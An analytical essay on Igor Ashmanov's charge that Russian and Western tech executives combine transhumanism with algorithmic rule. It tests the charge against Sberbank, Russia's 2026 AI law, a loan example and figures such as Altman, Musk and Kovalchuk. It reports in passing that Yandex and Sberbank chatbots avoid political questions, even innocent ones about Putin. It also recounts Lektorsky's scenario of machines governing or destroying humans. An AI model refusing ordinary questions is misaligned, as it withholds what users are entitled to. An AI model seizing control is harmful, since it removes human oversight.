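# Igor Ashmanov's critique of transhumanism and the "digital elite"

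## Who Igor Ashmanov is and what the disputed terms mean

Igor Ashmanov is a Russian software entrepreneur and a member of the Human Rights Council (SPCh in Russian), which advises the Russian president on civil society and human rights. He made his career in software that searches and processes Russian text. He also publicly criticizes the people who run large digital systems, in Russia and elsewhere.

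Ashmanov argues that technology executives in Russia and abroad share an ideology that combines transhumanism (the wish to overcome biological limits such as ageing through technology) with technocracy (rule by technical experts). He says they see people as data and want them to be governed by algorithms.

### From algebra to the Human Rights Council

Ashmanov began in mathematics. His entry in Math-Net.Ru, a database of Russian mathematical work, lists a 1985 paper on group theory, a branch of abstract algebra, written with A. Yu. Ol'shanskii. It also lists a 1995 candidate's degree in technical sciences (roughly equivalent to a PhD) and an affiliation with the Ailamazyan Program Systems Institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences.

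His commercial work was mostly about language. He helped develop ORFO, a Russian spelling checker, was an executive at the search portal Rambler, and later founded Ashmanov and Partners, which helps businesses appear in search results. Another of his companies, Kribrum, collects and analyses what people post on social media, so critics could accuse him of doing what he condemns.

He was on the Human Rights Council by May 2024, when Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia's Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants* (2024) described a dispute over how such assistants answer questions. The council's chairman, Valery Fadeyev, had complained that the assistants made by Yandex, Russia's largest search company, avoid political questions. Alexander Kraynov, who directs AI development at Yandex, answered that avoidance was the best the company could do, since a wrong answer would probably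 lead to a ban. Ashmanov argued instead that companies market these assistants as companions for children, and that a child "should have only one answer", a view he also held about teenagers and history.

That is an unusual objection for a critic of digital power. A liberal critic would worry that one company's software narrows the range of what a child hears, but Ashmanov, at least on this occasion, wanted that range to be narrower. He seems to object to who guides people and towards what, much more than to guidance itself.

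He also does not want Russia to give up on artificial intelligence, which he treats as a contest the country has to fight. According to the headline of Накануне.RU's *Ашманов*, a July 2026 interview with him, he said that Russia will not catch up with the United States in the field and needs "asymmetric" action.

His seat on the council also makes him something of an insider, because the president appoints its members. Ashmanov criticises powerful managers from that position, though the council has no power to compel anyone. Riddle, an online journal about Russian politics, takes a hostile view of the council. It recalled that real human rights defenders such as Lyudmila Alexeyeva of the Moscow Helsinki Group used to sit there, and it headed its account of a later meeting with Vladimir Putin "Lobbying instead of human rights advocacy". OpenSanctions' *Igor Stanislavovich ASHMANOV*, an entry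 in a database that gathers sanctions lists, marks him as a sanctioned person.

### What Russia is digitalising, and who runs it

Digitalisation is the transfer of public services, schooling, banking and records to digital systems. In Russia the word also refers to a state programme, currently a national project called "Data Economy and Digital Transformation of the State". According to www1.ru's *Цифровизация в России* (2025), one of its main goals is a network of connected services and databases that officials can use for day-to-day decisions and management.

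Citizens mostly encounter this as a website or phone app for applying to an office without queuing there. Ashmanov's argument concerns the databases behind the app. Once these are connected, an office can in principle combine records held by the tax service, the school and the clinic into a digital profile, which is the set of records, scores and predictions that a system keeps about one person. This saves a mother from carrying certificates between offices, but it also lets an official look her up.

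Government officials lead the programme. Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister and chief of the government staff, said early in 2026 that the government was working on "five to seven areas" where the use of AI needs legislation, the Institute of the Information Society (2026) reported from a meeting on the data economy.

Outsiders may find it harder to understand why a bank is so prominent. Sberbank, in which the state holds a controlling stake, organises AI Journey, the conference at which Putin speaks about AI. NEI Magazine's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions* described his tour of its exhibition in November 2025, where he saw a humanoid robot and a line of assistants built on the bank's language model, GigaChat, alongside a model from Yandex. German Gref, who heads Sberbank, and the minister for digital development accompanied him. Before the tour, Putin attended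 a 90-minute briefing at the headquarters of the bank, which builds software for public administration. Interfax's *Putin receives detailed information about AI development in Russia, world* (2025) reported that part of the briefing concerned the use of AI in public administration, according to his spokesman Dmitry Peskov.

Sovereignty is probably much of the reason a bank develops AI in Russia. Bryanski (2025), in *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*, reported that Putin wanted a single body to coordinate work on Russian generative models, which produce text and images, because he thinks such models can sway the views of entire nations. A state that will not rely on foreign models has to turn to the few domestic companies with the engineers and computers to make their own. Sberbank is one of these companies, is already under state control, and holds the payment records of a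 large part of the population. Ashmanov's opponents in Russia are therefore a mixed group of state bankers, officials and engineers at private firms. They do not all answer to the same people, and evidence about one of them cannot be taken as evidence about the rest.

Putin backs the programme but also warns against its excesses. In an April 2025 speech quoted by www1.ru, he asked the heads of municipalities not to let a "digital fence" rise between residents and local authorities. He went further on 1 October 2026, when he called for "careful digitalisation" and spoke against the uncontrolled use of AI in areas that affect moral development, according to РАПСИ's *Путин призвал к "бережной цифровизации" чувствительных для человека сфер* (2026). RT's *Путин* (2026) adds that he called a possible "digital totalitarianism" inhumane, gloomy and a dead end.

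Some critics prefer a harsher phrase, "digital concentration camp", a polemical name for a society in which digital surveillance takes away people's freedom. Lenta.ru's *Малофеев предупредил о риске технофашизма и цифрового концлагеря* (2026) reports that Konstantin Malofeev, the founder of the conservative channel Tsargrad, used the phrase in August 2026 when he attacked what he called the religion of Silicon Valley.

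### Four ideas that need not go together

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. Russia has an organised transhumanist group, the Российское Трансгуманистическое Движение (Russian Transhumanist Movement), which claims more than 5,000 supporters. Its stated aim is immortality and unlimited development for every person, together with safety for civilisation. Its projects include cryonics, which means freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later, and a systematic chart of human ageing. A person can support all of these aims and still want elected politicians to govern and human officials to decide who gets a loan.

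In the academic literature, posthumanism is close to the opposite of transhumanism, although the name suggests a stronger version of it. Posthumanism denies that humans hold a privileged place above animals, machines and other things. Merzlyakov (2022), in *Posthumanism vs. Transhumanism*, wrote that transhumanism inherits the Enlightenment's concern with man and tries to improve him, while posthumanism no longer puts man at the centre. He illustrated the posthumanist attitude with a quarrel on a social network about a vaccine for animals. One user complained that parents have to raise money for their children's medicines by text message, and another replied angrily that animals need saving too. Merzlyakov took the reply as a sign of a growing trend. One comment is weak evidence of a trend, but it does show that a person can rank animals beside children without being interested in brain implants.

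Merzlyakov, a Russian scholar at Moscow State University, shares Ashmanov's fear of people becoming objects of control, but he recommends transhumanism, which Ashmanov regards as part of the problem. Biology and psychology have made man predictable, Merzlyakov wrote, "and technology has made him controllable". He fears that automation will leave the economy with no need of people, and that posthumanism will then provide an excuse to stop valuing them. He argues that people would keep their standing if the technologies that improve them kept pace with the technologies that replace them. This is open to doubt, since the rich might get the improvements first and pull away from everyone else.

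Technocracy means rule by technical experts, or by their methods, in place of political choice. An independent central bank is a mild example, because a committee of economists sets the interest rate and ministers may not overrule it. A person can support this arrangement without having any opinion about immortality, and it doesn't depend on digital technology.

Algorithmic governance is the use of software to make or steer decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a benefit or a school place. In New York City, families rank the high schools they prefer, and a program matches pupils to places. A parent can support this use of algorithmic governance because it makes it harder to get a place through personal connections, and still reject technocracy by insisting that elected representatives write the program's rules.

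None of this refutes Ashmanov, because he is making a claim about a particular social circle, and its members can share ideas that are logically separate. But each part of the charge needs its own evidence for each person. A banker's interest in living to 150 is not evidence that he wants software to run the state, and his enthusiasm for automated lending doesn't show what he thinks about death.

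### Two meanings of "digital elite"

Ashmanov's argument requires "digital elite" to mean the people who own, build or run the large digital systems and so hold everyone else's data. Their power comes from their position, so membership depends on access to the data rather than on intelligence, and even a dull administrator with access to the database belongs.

Russian officials also speak of a digital elite, and they credit the warning about it to Putin. In July 2026 Fadeyev presented a report on AI and the danger of dehumanisation to a commission at the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament. *Главная угроза эпохи* (2026), an article in the government newspaper Российская газета, paraphrases his reminder that the president had more than once warned against a deep split between a digital elite and people who will be trained to press iPhone buttons without thinking. The article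 gives no date or place for Putin's words.

Putin was quoted making broadly similar remarks in the following months. On 11 August 2026 he met young scientists at Novosibirsk State University and asked Maksim Emelyanov, who teaches at its Institute of Intelligent Robotics, whether there was a threat of people dividing into an "intellectual elite" and those who just press buttons. Emelyanov replied that education has to organize how people deal with AI so that they can still think for themselves, according to Первый канал's *Путин обсудил вероятность разделения людей на элиту и «нажимающих кнопки»* (2026). Nemoskva's *Gray matter is shrinking* (2026) has a fuller version, in which Putin compares the button-pressers' brains to shagreen leather, an allusion to Balzac's novel about a magic skin that shrinks with every wish.

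Putin returned to the subject on 5 October, in a video call with prize-winning teachers. He told them that Russia must not end up with an intellectual elite "whom we taught to think" and others who fall behind in their mental development. Российская газета's *Путин* (2026) reports that he wanted everyone to have the same opportunities and urged people to keep training their minds instead of just pressing buttons. At the AI Journey conference in November 2025, he had already asked for equal access to technology and cautioned against too much AI in education, according to TASS's *Putin does not use AI in his daily routine*.

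In both 2026 remarks the elite is "intellectual"; the word "digital" comes from Fadeyev. He spoke in July, before either remark, so he may have been referring to an earlier speech or paraphrasing the president. The choice of adjective changes the complaint. An intellectual elite consists of people who have learned to think, and the danger is that schools produce too few of them. The natural remedy is better teaching, which would not threaten anyone at Sberbank. If the elite consists of those who hold the data, better teaching would not weaken their position, and the state would have to limit what they may collect and what they may do with it. Putin's warning therefore gives Ashmanov plenty of vocabulary but less support for his critique.

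## The charge that executives treat people as data and want algorithms to govern

Ashmanov's charge that executives see people as data and want algorithms to govern them is easier to test as a chain of four premises. The wording here is a reconstruction, not a quotation.

1. A small number of owners, developers and administrators hold records about almost everyone else.
2. Holding the records gives them power over the people described, who can neither check the records nor refuse to supply them.
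3. Working with the records changes how the holders think, so that they see people as objects to sort, predict and correct.
4. They therefore pass decisions about people to algorithms, and want this to go further.

A reader could accept that Sberbank has a worrying amount of data and power and still doubt that its managers share any particular view of humanity.

### A loan application, step by step

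In an invented case, Marina, a seamstress, asks her bank for a loan of 100,000 roubles. The bank has six years of her card payments (premise 1). It can refuse her, and she has no way to find out which payments counted against her (premise 2). Its software estimates from the payments a 9% chance that she will not repay, and the lending department now treats her as that number (premise 3). The bank has set its cut-off at about 6%, so the software refuses her and no employee opens her file (premise 4).

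Suppose the bank earns 4,000 roubles when a borrower repays such a loan and loses 60,000 when one defaults. It breaks even at a default risk of 6.25%. At 9% it would lose 1,760 roubles on the average loan, so it has a good reason to refuse. But if the score is accurate, 91 of every 100 applicants like Marina would have repaid.

A banker could make that calculation without having a low opinion of people. A village moneylender with a good memory would reason in much the same way. This is a problem for premise 3, because ordinary commercial caution can produce the behaviour that Ashmanov attributes to an ideology.

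Human review could prevent a low score from automatically leading to a refusal. Say Marina's income looks irregular because she used to do seasonal work, but last month she signed a permanent contract. An employee who reads the contract can approve the loan, if he has time to read it and permission to overrule the software. If he confirms the score in 999 cases out of 1,000, the review is probably a formality. RT reported that Valery Fadeev of the Human Rights Council warned in November 2026 against trusting AI too much. A tired loan officer is likely to do that.

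Russian law already gives Marina some protection. Article 16 of the law on personal data forbids decisions with legal consequences that rest on automated processing alone, unless the person has agreed in writing or another federal law allows them. An applicant may also object to such a decision. The consent exception weakens this protection, since a bank can give her the consent form along with the application.

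### Who holds the data

Fadeev made a similar complaint about consent in July 2026, when he presented the report on dehumanisation to the Federation Council. The constitution forbids anyone to collect information about a person's private life without consent, and companies can answer that everybody clicked "agree". Fadeev said people had no real choice, because the alternative was exclusion from digital life. According to Российская газета, he also said that anyone can now quickly and cheaply gather more about a citizen than the KGB ever dreamed of.

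He meant this as a warning about technology companies, but it is hard to reconcile with premise 1. If a stranger can buy a dossier cheaply, the data has leaked well beyond any elite. Marina is then in as much danger from a jealous ex-husband as from a bank director, and a remedy aimed only at directors would not protect her from him.

A more serious objection is that the state, not a class of executives, may be the main driver. In *Is Russia Heading Towards Digital Stalinism?* (2022), the sociologist David Khumaryan traced the programme to Mikhail Mishustin, who came from the tax service to become prime minister in January 2020. Analysts attributed his surprise appointment to his success in digitalising tax collection. Mishustin promised to digitalise public administration as a whole, and to use AI and large-scale data analysis to improve social services and labour relations. Khumaryan thought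 that such plans became a political programme only after the invasion of Ukraine, when "technological sovereignty" became a state goal.

A later account also describes the order as coming from the top, with engineers carrying it out. Andrey Vorobyov, who chairs the State Council's commission on the data economy, told its members in February 2026 that the president had ordered a national plan for generative AI. The commission and the regions were to propose successful practices for others to copy, according to Институт развития информационного общества's *IIS representative participated in a meeting of the State Council Commission* (2026).

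The state also runs the most coercive systems itself. Private engineers may have written some of the software, but a bank's management does not decide whom the police detain. Veridica's *The Surveillance State*, an interview with the investigative journalist Andrey Zakharov, describes how these systems were built over more than a decade, from SORM, the equipment that lets the security services intercept communications, to MAX, a messenger that the state promotes. *Human Rights and New Technology in Russia* (2023), a submission to the UN by the Russian rights groups OVD-Info and Roskomsvoboda, complained that Russia has no standards for applying new technologies and found violations especially common in facial recognition and online censorship.

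Ashmanov could answer that his definition of the digital elite also includes officials with access to the databases. That would save premise 1 but make the charge less interesting, because the group would then include tax inspectors and police officers, who were interested in other people's records long before Silicon Valley existed.

Ashmanov himself belongs to the elite by the same definition. Critics can fairly ask why the files of Kribrum, his social media monitoring company, should worry anyone less than Sberbank's. One difference is that users publish posts for others to read, unlike their bank statements. But a thousand public remarks, sorted by author and date, can still reveal things the author never meant to tell anyone. Fadeev pointed out that a young man who got drunk at his graduation party will not necessarily become an alcoholic. His example applies to Kribrum's business too,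 because employers are most likely to learn about that party from social media.

The inconsistency does not prove Ashmanov wrong, since someone who sells monitoring software may know better than most what it can do. But any rule he proposes for those who hold data should also apply to Kribrum, and whether he accepts that is a fair test of his sincerity.

### How much power the data gives

Alexander Auzan, dean of the economics faculty at Moscow State University, doubts that platforms rule their users. He rejects the theory of "techno-feudalism", which the Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis made popular, because feudalism implies violence. Auzan told a club of digital lawyers in June 2026 that nobody stops a "digital peasant" from moving to another platform, Российская газета reported. He was not replying to Ashmanov, but his argument is directly relevant to premise 2.

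It works well for a music service or an online shop. It works less well for Marina, because Russian banks share credit histories through credit bureaux, so the next bank will see her record. It doesn't work at all for a state register, which has no competitor. Premise 2 is therefore strongest where the state holds the data or compels its exchange, and weakest for the consumer platforms that critics of Silicon Valley usually have in mind.

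Formal powers also require people and machines to exercise them, and Khumaryan argued in 2022 that Russia was short of both. In Moscow there were only 1.9 active CVs for each IT vacancy between May 2021 and February 2022, compared with eight in science and education. Estimates of the number of IT specialists who left in the first months of the war ranged from 40,000 to 70,000, out of a workforce of between half a million and a million, so the country may have lost 4% to 14% of the people who could build such systems. Microchips and servers were also hard to replace. Khumaryan still expected the regime to drift towards harsh digital control because the benefits to it were so obvious, but he thought it unlikely to get there.

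His figures date from before language models could write much of a programmer's code, so a shortage of programmers is now less of an obstacle. The shortage also hinders total control much more than it hinders everyday decisions, since a bank needs only one working model and a database to refuse Marina. Zakharov thinks that Russian surveillance relies above all on fear. A state that relies on fear can manage with fewer engineers, because it has to catch only some people to frighten the rest.

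A subtler limit is that people use little of the data. The sociologist Olga Gavrilenko (2023), in *Социальные технологии в эпоху «надзорного капитализма»*, a study of surveillance capitalism and the power of algorithms, calls this unused data "dark data". Her example is the biometric gate at an office entrance, which records every arrival and departure, though the management only looks up the occasional latecomer. She quotes a prediction that platforms will not achieve the total control people fear, because much of social life cannot be digitised and AI is limited in how it can interpret behaviour. The claim about AI looks weaker than it did in 2023. Records that nobody reads today also remain available to anyone who takes an interest in them later.

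### Whether holding data changes how people think

Ashmanov's charge depends mostly on premise 3, which is the hardest to prove because it concerns what other people believe. Gavrilenko calls the supposed belief "dataism", a term she takes from the media scholar José van Dijck, and defines it as the conviction that measurement can capture all of social life, together with trust in whoever collects and interprets the data. Her main example is the American computer scientist Alex Pentland, whose "social physics" uses mathematics to study how information influences behaviour. In her reading, Pentland treats a person as a component in a machine built from algorithms. She adds that he developed the theory mostly to predict what consumers will do, though governments could use it too.

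That shows that some researchers hold this outlook, but not that Russian executives do. The most quoted evidence that the executives hold it is a remark by Sberbank's German Gref.

In June 2012 Gref spoke at a session of the St Petersburg International Economic Forum on whether crowds or authoritarian leaders make better decisions. Other speakers had favoured giving the public a larger role, which Gref said frightened him because it meant handing power to the population. He argued that people with knowledge do not want to be manipulated, and that governing large numbers of people always involves some manipulation. He said that the keepers of the teachings of Confucius, Lao Tzu and the Kabbalah had hidden or disguised them, and asked how anyone could govern a society in which everybody has equal access to information.

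Listeners have disagreed about Gref's tone ever since. If he meant it literally, this is an alarming thing for a banker to believe, but the setting suggests he may have been provoking a panel he found too comfortable. Sberbank itself had begun to collect ideas from the public through crowdsourcing, which would be an odd policy if he sincerely feared an informed population.

Even taken literally, Gref's remarks are not enough to support Ashmanov's charge. Gref was talking about what the public may know, not what a bank knows about the public, and he did not propose that software should govern anyone. There is also no sign that data gave him the idea. He was Russia's economy minister from 2000 to 2007 and could easily have formed a low view of mass participation in government during that time.

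Gref's remark is also uncomfortably close to Ashmanov's own view that a child should get only one answer from a voice assistant. Gref was worried about adults, which is an important difference because every society filters what it tells children. Still, both men think unrestricted access to information can make people harder to guide, and Ashmanov considers guidance a duty.

Ashmanov has also explained the enthusiasts without reference to ideology. In conference conclusions published by investinregions.ru, he conceded that digital technology was already part of life but called its current extent "a ridiculous digital obesity". Its defenders, he said, seemed to be adults protecting their own addictions, who could not imagine themselves without a smartphone. This differs from the theory in premise 3, in which they look down on the masses as data. Addicts would share the masses' weakness, though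 with more influence over policy. If Ashmanov is right about the addiction, the defenders need to use their phones less, and exposing a hidden creed would do little good.

Ashmanov's own career is also a counterexample. He has spent decades working on software that processes what other people write, yet he became a critic of treating people as data. He may be an exception, but his case shows that not everyone who does this work adopts that outlook.

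### Why decisions pass to software

The people who automate decisions usually give practical reasons. Alexander Khinshtein, who then chaired the State Duma's committee on information policy, pointed out in the same conference conclusions that digital systems already direct air traffic and railways and supply homes with heat and water. He said most people can no longer imagine life without such services. Mishustin promised to remove bureaucracy from most administrative processes, and Khumaryan, a critic of the government, expected educated residents of the big cities to like the result.

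Another argument for algorithms is that they can reduce corruption. An official who can waive a rule can sell the waiver, which he can't do if software applies the rule to everybody. But this is also an argument against human review, since an employee who can make an exception for Marina because of her new contract can also make one for his cousin. A bank or ministry has to choose how much discretion to allow, and it will make some mistakes either way. Requiring a written reason for each exception, and having a second person check it, would probably reduce favouritism while still allowing exceptions for people like Marina.

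Automation also appeals because it looks neutral. The philosopher Svetlana Shibarshina (2023), in *Эволюция алгоритмов*, describes how technocratic management turns a complicated social problem into a well-defined one that an algorithm can solve. In a "smart city", for instance, managers treat every aspect of urban life as something to measure and control, and present the result as free of human prejudice. Shibarshina objects that algorithms absorb prejudices from old records, that companies keep the details as trade secrets, and that in complex cases even the developers don't know how a program reaches its results.

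Her article partly supports Ashmanov's suspicion, because she locates the problem in some people's control over masses of others rather than in the machines. But she also agrees with earlier research that technocrats never became an organised political force, although they influence economic policy. This goes against his view, since technocratic methods can therefore spread through an administration without a technocratic party or a shared faith to push them.

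Shibarshina does not think openness alone would solve the problem, because most citizens could not judge an algorithm themselves and would have to rely on experts, whom they also distrust. But Marina doesn't need to understand the model to say that the bank has missed her contract, and a right to correct the facts would help her more than seeing the code.

Predictions can also be wrong. Gavrilenko cites Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu epidemics from people's searches. It once estimated the share of likely patients at twice the true figure, and it missed the 2009 swine flu epidemic. Counting actual patients soon reveals an error in a flu forecast, but a bank that wrongly refuses a loan never learns that the applicant would have repaid, so the error can stay in the system for years.

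### What Ashmanov wants, and the 2026 law on AI

Ashmanov's recorded wishes are for less digital technology in everyday life and for single, approved answers for children. These concern quantity and content more than procedure, so a bank could not use them to decide how to treat a loan applicant.

Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russia* describes an online round table of the Human Rights Council in which Ashmanov took part. At the meeting, Fadeev proposed a special commission on digital risks to human rights. The risks he listed included surveillance, manipulation through advertising and politics, and censorship by commercial companies.

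The report that Fadeev presented in July 2026 goes further and draws five "red lines". Digital systems should not have the final word on fundamental questions of human life, the body and human nature. Laws and court sentences need human authors. People must not hand the core of cultural work to a machine, leave a child's mental development to an autonomous tutor, or let autonomous systems control nuclear weapons. The report also warns that actions on a person's profile can change his access to work, credit and education, and that the output of an algorithm that relies on the past must not be treated as a final verdict. Yet the five lines do not clearly prohibit everyday harms of this kind, such as a refused loan.

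Later that month Russia adopted its first framework law on AI. The State Duma passed it on 8 July, the Federation Council approved it on 17 July and Putin signed it on 26 July, according to Вести.ru's *Путин подписал закон, закладывающий правовую основу для развития ИИ в России* (2026). It covers large foundation models, which are general-purpose systems that write text, draw pictures and analyse data. According to Говорит Москва's *Президент России подписал базовый закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), the law's purposes are faster development and adoption of these models, technological independence, the safety of the person and society, more effective public administration and an innovative economy.

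This law is mainly meant to promote an industry. It creates two categories of model, "sovereign" models, which may use only Russian components, and "national" models, which may also use open foreign ones. Developers may train Russian models on publicly available material without infringing copyright, and both kinds must conform to Russian law and to traditional spiritual and moral values, Российская газета reported. The law also gives developers of both kinds access to state data, according to Life.ru's *Путин подписал закон о разработке и внедрении ИИ-моделей в России* (2026).

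The law's rule on values goes some way towards the single answer that Ashmanov wants children to hear. But its provision on access to state data adds to the concern in premise 1, because it gives a few large developers, presumably including Sberbank, more data than they had before. The more of that data concerns identifiable people, the more it strengthens his case.

The rule on values is also relevant to who is in charge. Boris Rapoport, a Kremlin official, told a congress of political consultants on 2 December 2026 that the state needs to build its preferred ideology into AI quickly because, by his count, more than half of Russian AI users rely on foreign models. Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026) reports the speech and introduces an interview with the researcher Anna Ryzhova, who explains why the chatbots of Sberbank and Yandex refuse to answer even innocent questions about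 Putin, and why Russian civil society has no say when the state makes AI policy. The companies that Ashmanov accuses of wanting to govern people by algorithm do not seem free to let their own products discuss the president.

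## The charge that technology executives are transhumanists

Because Ashmanov accuses a class of people, testing the charge means looking at what particular people have said. Critics of transhumanism often cite the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Klaus Schwab, who founded the World Economic Forum, and the businessmen Elon Musk and Sam Altman. In Russia the obvious candidates are the entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov and the physicist Mikhail Kovalchuk. These seven are test cases, and the list is not Ashmanov's own.

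Someone who talks about merging humans with machines may be recommending it, predicting it or warning against it. Short clips on social media tend to obscure this distinction, which is very important when judging whether an executive is a transhumanist.

### Those who recommend it

Itskov is the easiest to classify, because he is plainly a transhumanist. He led a project called Avatar and the Global Future 2045 movement, and Danaylov (2012), in *Dmitry Itskov*, introduced him to English-speaking futurists after seeing him present his plans at the Singularity Summit. Itskov wanted a remote-controlled robot body by about 2020, one that could house a transplanted human brain by 2025, an artificial brain holding a person's mind by 2035 and a hologram-like body by 2045. The 2025 deadline has passed, and no human brain lives in an artificial body. Itskov made his money in online media and never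 ran anything on the scale of Sberbank, so his views are weak evidence about the people who hold the data.

Kurzweil both predicts and recommends that people merge with their machines. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he forecast that this would happen by about 2045 and promised that "our mortality will be in our own hands". In 2012 he joined Google, one of the largest data companies in the world, but as an engineer rather than as the person in charge.

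Altman, who heads OpenAI, is a better example for Ashmanov. In a 2017 essay, "The Merge", he wrote that a merger with AI was probably the best outcome people could hope for. He reasoned that two species will come into conflict if both want something only one can have, so humans and AI should be on one team. He wrote that the merger could mean electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. He expected humans to become the first species to design its own descendants. *Предательство* ("Betrayal"; Shabaeva, 2026), an article for a Russian political news agency, opens with a long translated passage from the essay.

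Altman also thought the merger had already begun. He wrote that phones tell us what to do and when, social networks determine how we feel, and search engines decide what we think, all through algorithms that no human can understand any longer. This closely resembles Ashmanov's own critique, but Altman included himself among those under control. He found the algorithms very hard to resist and had to make a real effort to overcome a strong dependence on the internet.

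Altman's confession fits Ashmanov's remark about adults protecting their own addictions better than his picture of managers who look down on everyone else as data. It doesn't clear Altman, though, because he described losing control himself and then recommended more of what had caused it.

Musk recommends a merger mainly as a defence. He founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, and told an audience in Dubai in 2017 that he expected "a closer merger of biological intelligence and digital intelligence". In 2014 he had written on Twitter that he hoped humans were not just the "boot loader" for digital superintelligence, but that this looked increasingly probable. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Altman used the same metaphor in his essay.

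The philosopher Émile Torres attributed such echoes to a shared worldview. Torres (2025), in *Tech Capitalists Don't Care About Humans. Literally*, argued that many technology magnates, including the investor Peter Thiel and Musk, regard the replacement of humanity by digital posthumans as progress. This is the closest Western counterpart to Ashmanov's charge that the elite treat people as data, and it is harsher because it accuses them of welcoming humanity's replacement.

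The most famous evidence for Torres's side came in 2025, when the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel whether the human race should endure and Thiel hesitated. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* reports that Douthat had just said that some people in AI hoped to create a successor species or to merge mind and machine. The article is very critical of Thiel but grants that his own vision is slightly different from the successor species. When the conversation turned to uploading minds to computers, Thiel said he would rather keep his body.

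Itskov, Thiel, Musk and Altman are all transhumanists or close to it, but they disagree about what should come next, and in particular about whether anything should replace human beings. Itskov wants to leave the body behind, while Thiel wants to keep his. Musk wants implants so that machines do not overtake us, and Altman would count a good friendship with a chatbot as a form of merging with machines.

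### Those who predict it or warn against it

Harari belongs to a different group, although his most quoted sentences sound more extreme than Altman's. He told the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2018 that "we are probably one of the last generations of Homo sapiens". On its own, that sentence makes him sound like an enthusiast, but in the same speech he warned that too much data in too few hands would split humanity into different species, and called for rules on who owns it. The rest of the speech is close to Ashmanov's own complaint about a digital elite.

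Sarah Spiekermann, a professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, is more critical of Harari. In *Why Harari might not be the best political advisor you can pick*, Spiekermann (2022) analysed the content of his book *Homo Deus*, which has sold more than two million copies and is available in 40 languages. She called the book a milestone in making transhumanist ideology respectable to the general public. She also described transhumanism as a heavily funded ideology that drives the digital transformation "from the top", which is close to Ashmanov's view. However, her criticism of Harari concerns his influence, and he could have popularised transhumanism while finding it frightening.

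Opponents have treated Schwab's phrases similarly. In a 2016 essay, he wrote that the "fourth industrial revolution", his name for the current wave of new technologies, was "blurring the lines between the physical, digital, and biological spheres". Opponents read this as a plan to put chips in people. In the same essay, he warned that the revolution could "robotize" humanity and deprive us of our heart and soul. Schwab was mostly making predictions, with an optimism typical of someone who organises conferences for the companies involved.

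Kovalchuk's case needs the most care because a short excerpt from his speech can reverse its meaning. He heads the Kurchatov Institute, a large state research centre in Moscow, and spoke to the Federation Council on 30 September 2015. He said elites had always tried to make everyone else serve them, first through slavery and later through feudalism and capitalism. They had failed each time because the servants were biologically the same as their masters and eventually wanted to be masters too. Science, he said, could now remove that obstacle by breeding a "service human" with limited self-awareness, controlled reproduction and a diet of cheap genetically modified food.

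Kovalchuk was describing a danger, and he blamed it on an elite that wants servants. His accusation was much like Ashmanov's, and he made it more than two years before Harari's speech in Davos. Citing Kovalchuk's speech as proof that he wants to breed service humans reverses its meaning.

Still, Kovalchuk added that nobody could prevent this development and that Russia had to understand what place it could take in such a civilisation, which is an odd conclusion to draw about a crime. He also headed an institute that depends on state money, so he had a reason to make the technology sound both terrible and unavoidable.

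In *Гуманизм против трансгуманизма* ("Humanism versus Transhumanism"), the philosopher Vladislav Lektorsky (2025), a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, argued that transhumanists present a project as a forecast when they make predictions of this kind. A forecast, in his terms, concerns events that happen whatever we do, such as the movement of the planets, while a project comes true only if people carry it out. When people believe the transhumanists' forecast and act on it, they bring about the predicted event, and the forecast appears to have been correct. Lektorsky used Karl Popper's term for this, the "Oedipus effect", named after the king whose response to a prophecy brought it about.

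This helps Ashmanov's case because it explains how someone who only predicts a merger of humans and machines could help cause one. If investors believe that brain implants are inevitable, they will want to own the company that makes them. But the argument has to apply to everyone, including critics. Kovalchuk told a chamber of parliament that nobody could stop the service human, so by this standard he promoted the idea too, as does any critic who describes the triumph of the digital elite as settled. The effect can show that a prediction is dangerous, but not that the person who made it wanted the result.

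### From improving people to ruling them

Even a confirmed transhumanist does not necessarily want power over other people. The Transhumanist Declaration, which an international group first drafted in 1998 and Humanity+ adopted in its current form in 2009, supports "wide personal choice" over techniques such as memory aids, life extension and cryonics. It also says that policy should respect autonomy and individual rights and take risks seriously. It does not call for rule by experts or software in any of its eight points.

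However, people who are free to refuse an enhancement can still be pressured into accepting it. Suppose haulage companies start to prefer drivers with an implant that keeps them alert. A driver could still refuse the implant, but after a few years nobody would employ him. A supporter of the Declaration could reasonably reply that labour law should protect him, but this means that personal choice needs political limits on employers.

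Enhancing children is even harder to defend as individual choice, because the person who has to live with the result isn't the one who chooses. The Declaration includes reproductive technologies among the things people should be free to use. Lektorsky objected that changing an embryo's genes would let parents make a child to order.

Lektorsky's more basic question is what counts as an improvement. Doctors treating a disease know roughly what a healthy body does, but nobody has a similar standard for a better human being. He doubted that someone who slept less and ran faster would be better for it, and he thought that the results of thinking depend much more on its content and methods, which come from culture, than on its speed. If he is right, someone has to set the standard. Enhancement stays a private matter as long as each adult sets it for himself, but it becomes a way of ruling people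 once an employer or a ministry sets it, and in that case Ashmanov's suspicion has a basis.

Danila Medvedev is the strongest evidence that some transhumanists want to go that way. Realnoe Vremya's *Futurologist Medvedev about cryonics, immortality and pandemic* introduces him as a well-known Russian futurologist who promotes immortality, cryonics and turning people into cyborgs, and who had his grandmother's brain frozen. His published aims include a global governance system with a transhumanist agenda. The Declaration's language of personal choice does not cover such a system, which would presumably spend public money on that agenda and set rules for people who never agreed to it.

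But environmentalists also want a global agenda, and most of them are democrats, so wanting one does not imply wanting rule by algorithm. Medvedev has the most explicit programme for government, but he has very little power and is among those least able to carry it out. In the same interview he discussed why the state pays futurologists no attention, a complaint that a member of a ruling elite would be unlikely to make.

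Lektorsky came closest to linking transhumanism with rule by machines. He imagined a society of people who live forever on digital media. They would not need children, and because nothing bad could happen to anyone, they would not need courage or compassion either. They would not even be responsible for their actions, since superintelligent systems would look after everything. He also described a more radical version of transhumanism, in which machines are the next stage of evolution and either govern the remaining humans or destroy them as useless. He concluded that transhumanism proposes handing vital decisions to AI, and that people must not do this.

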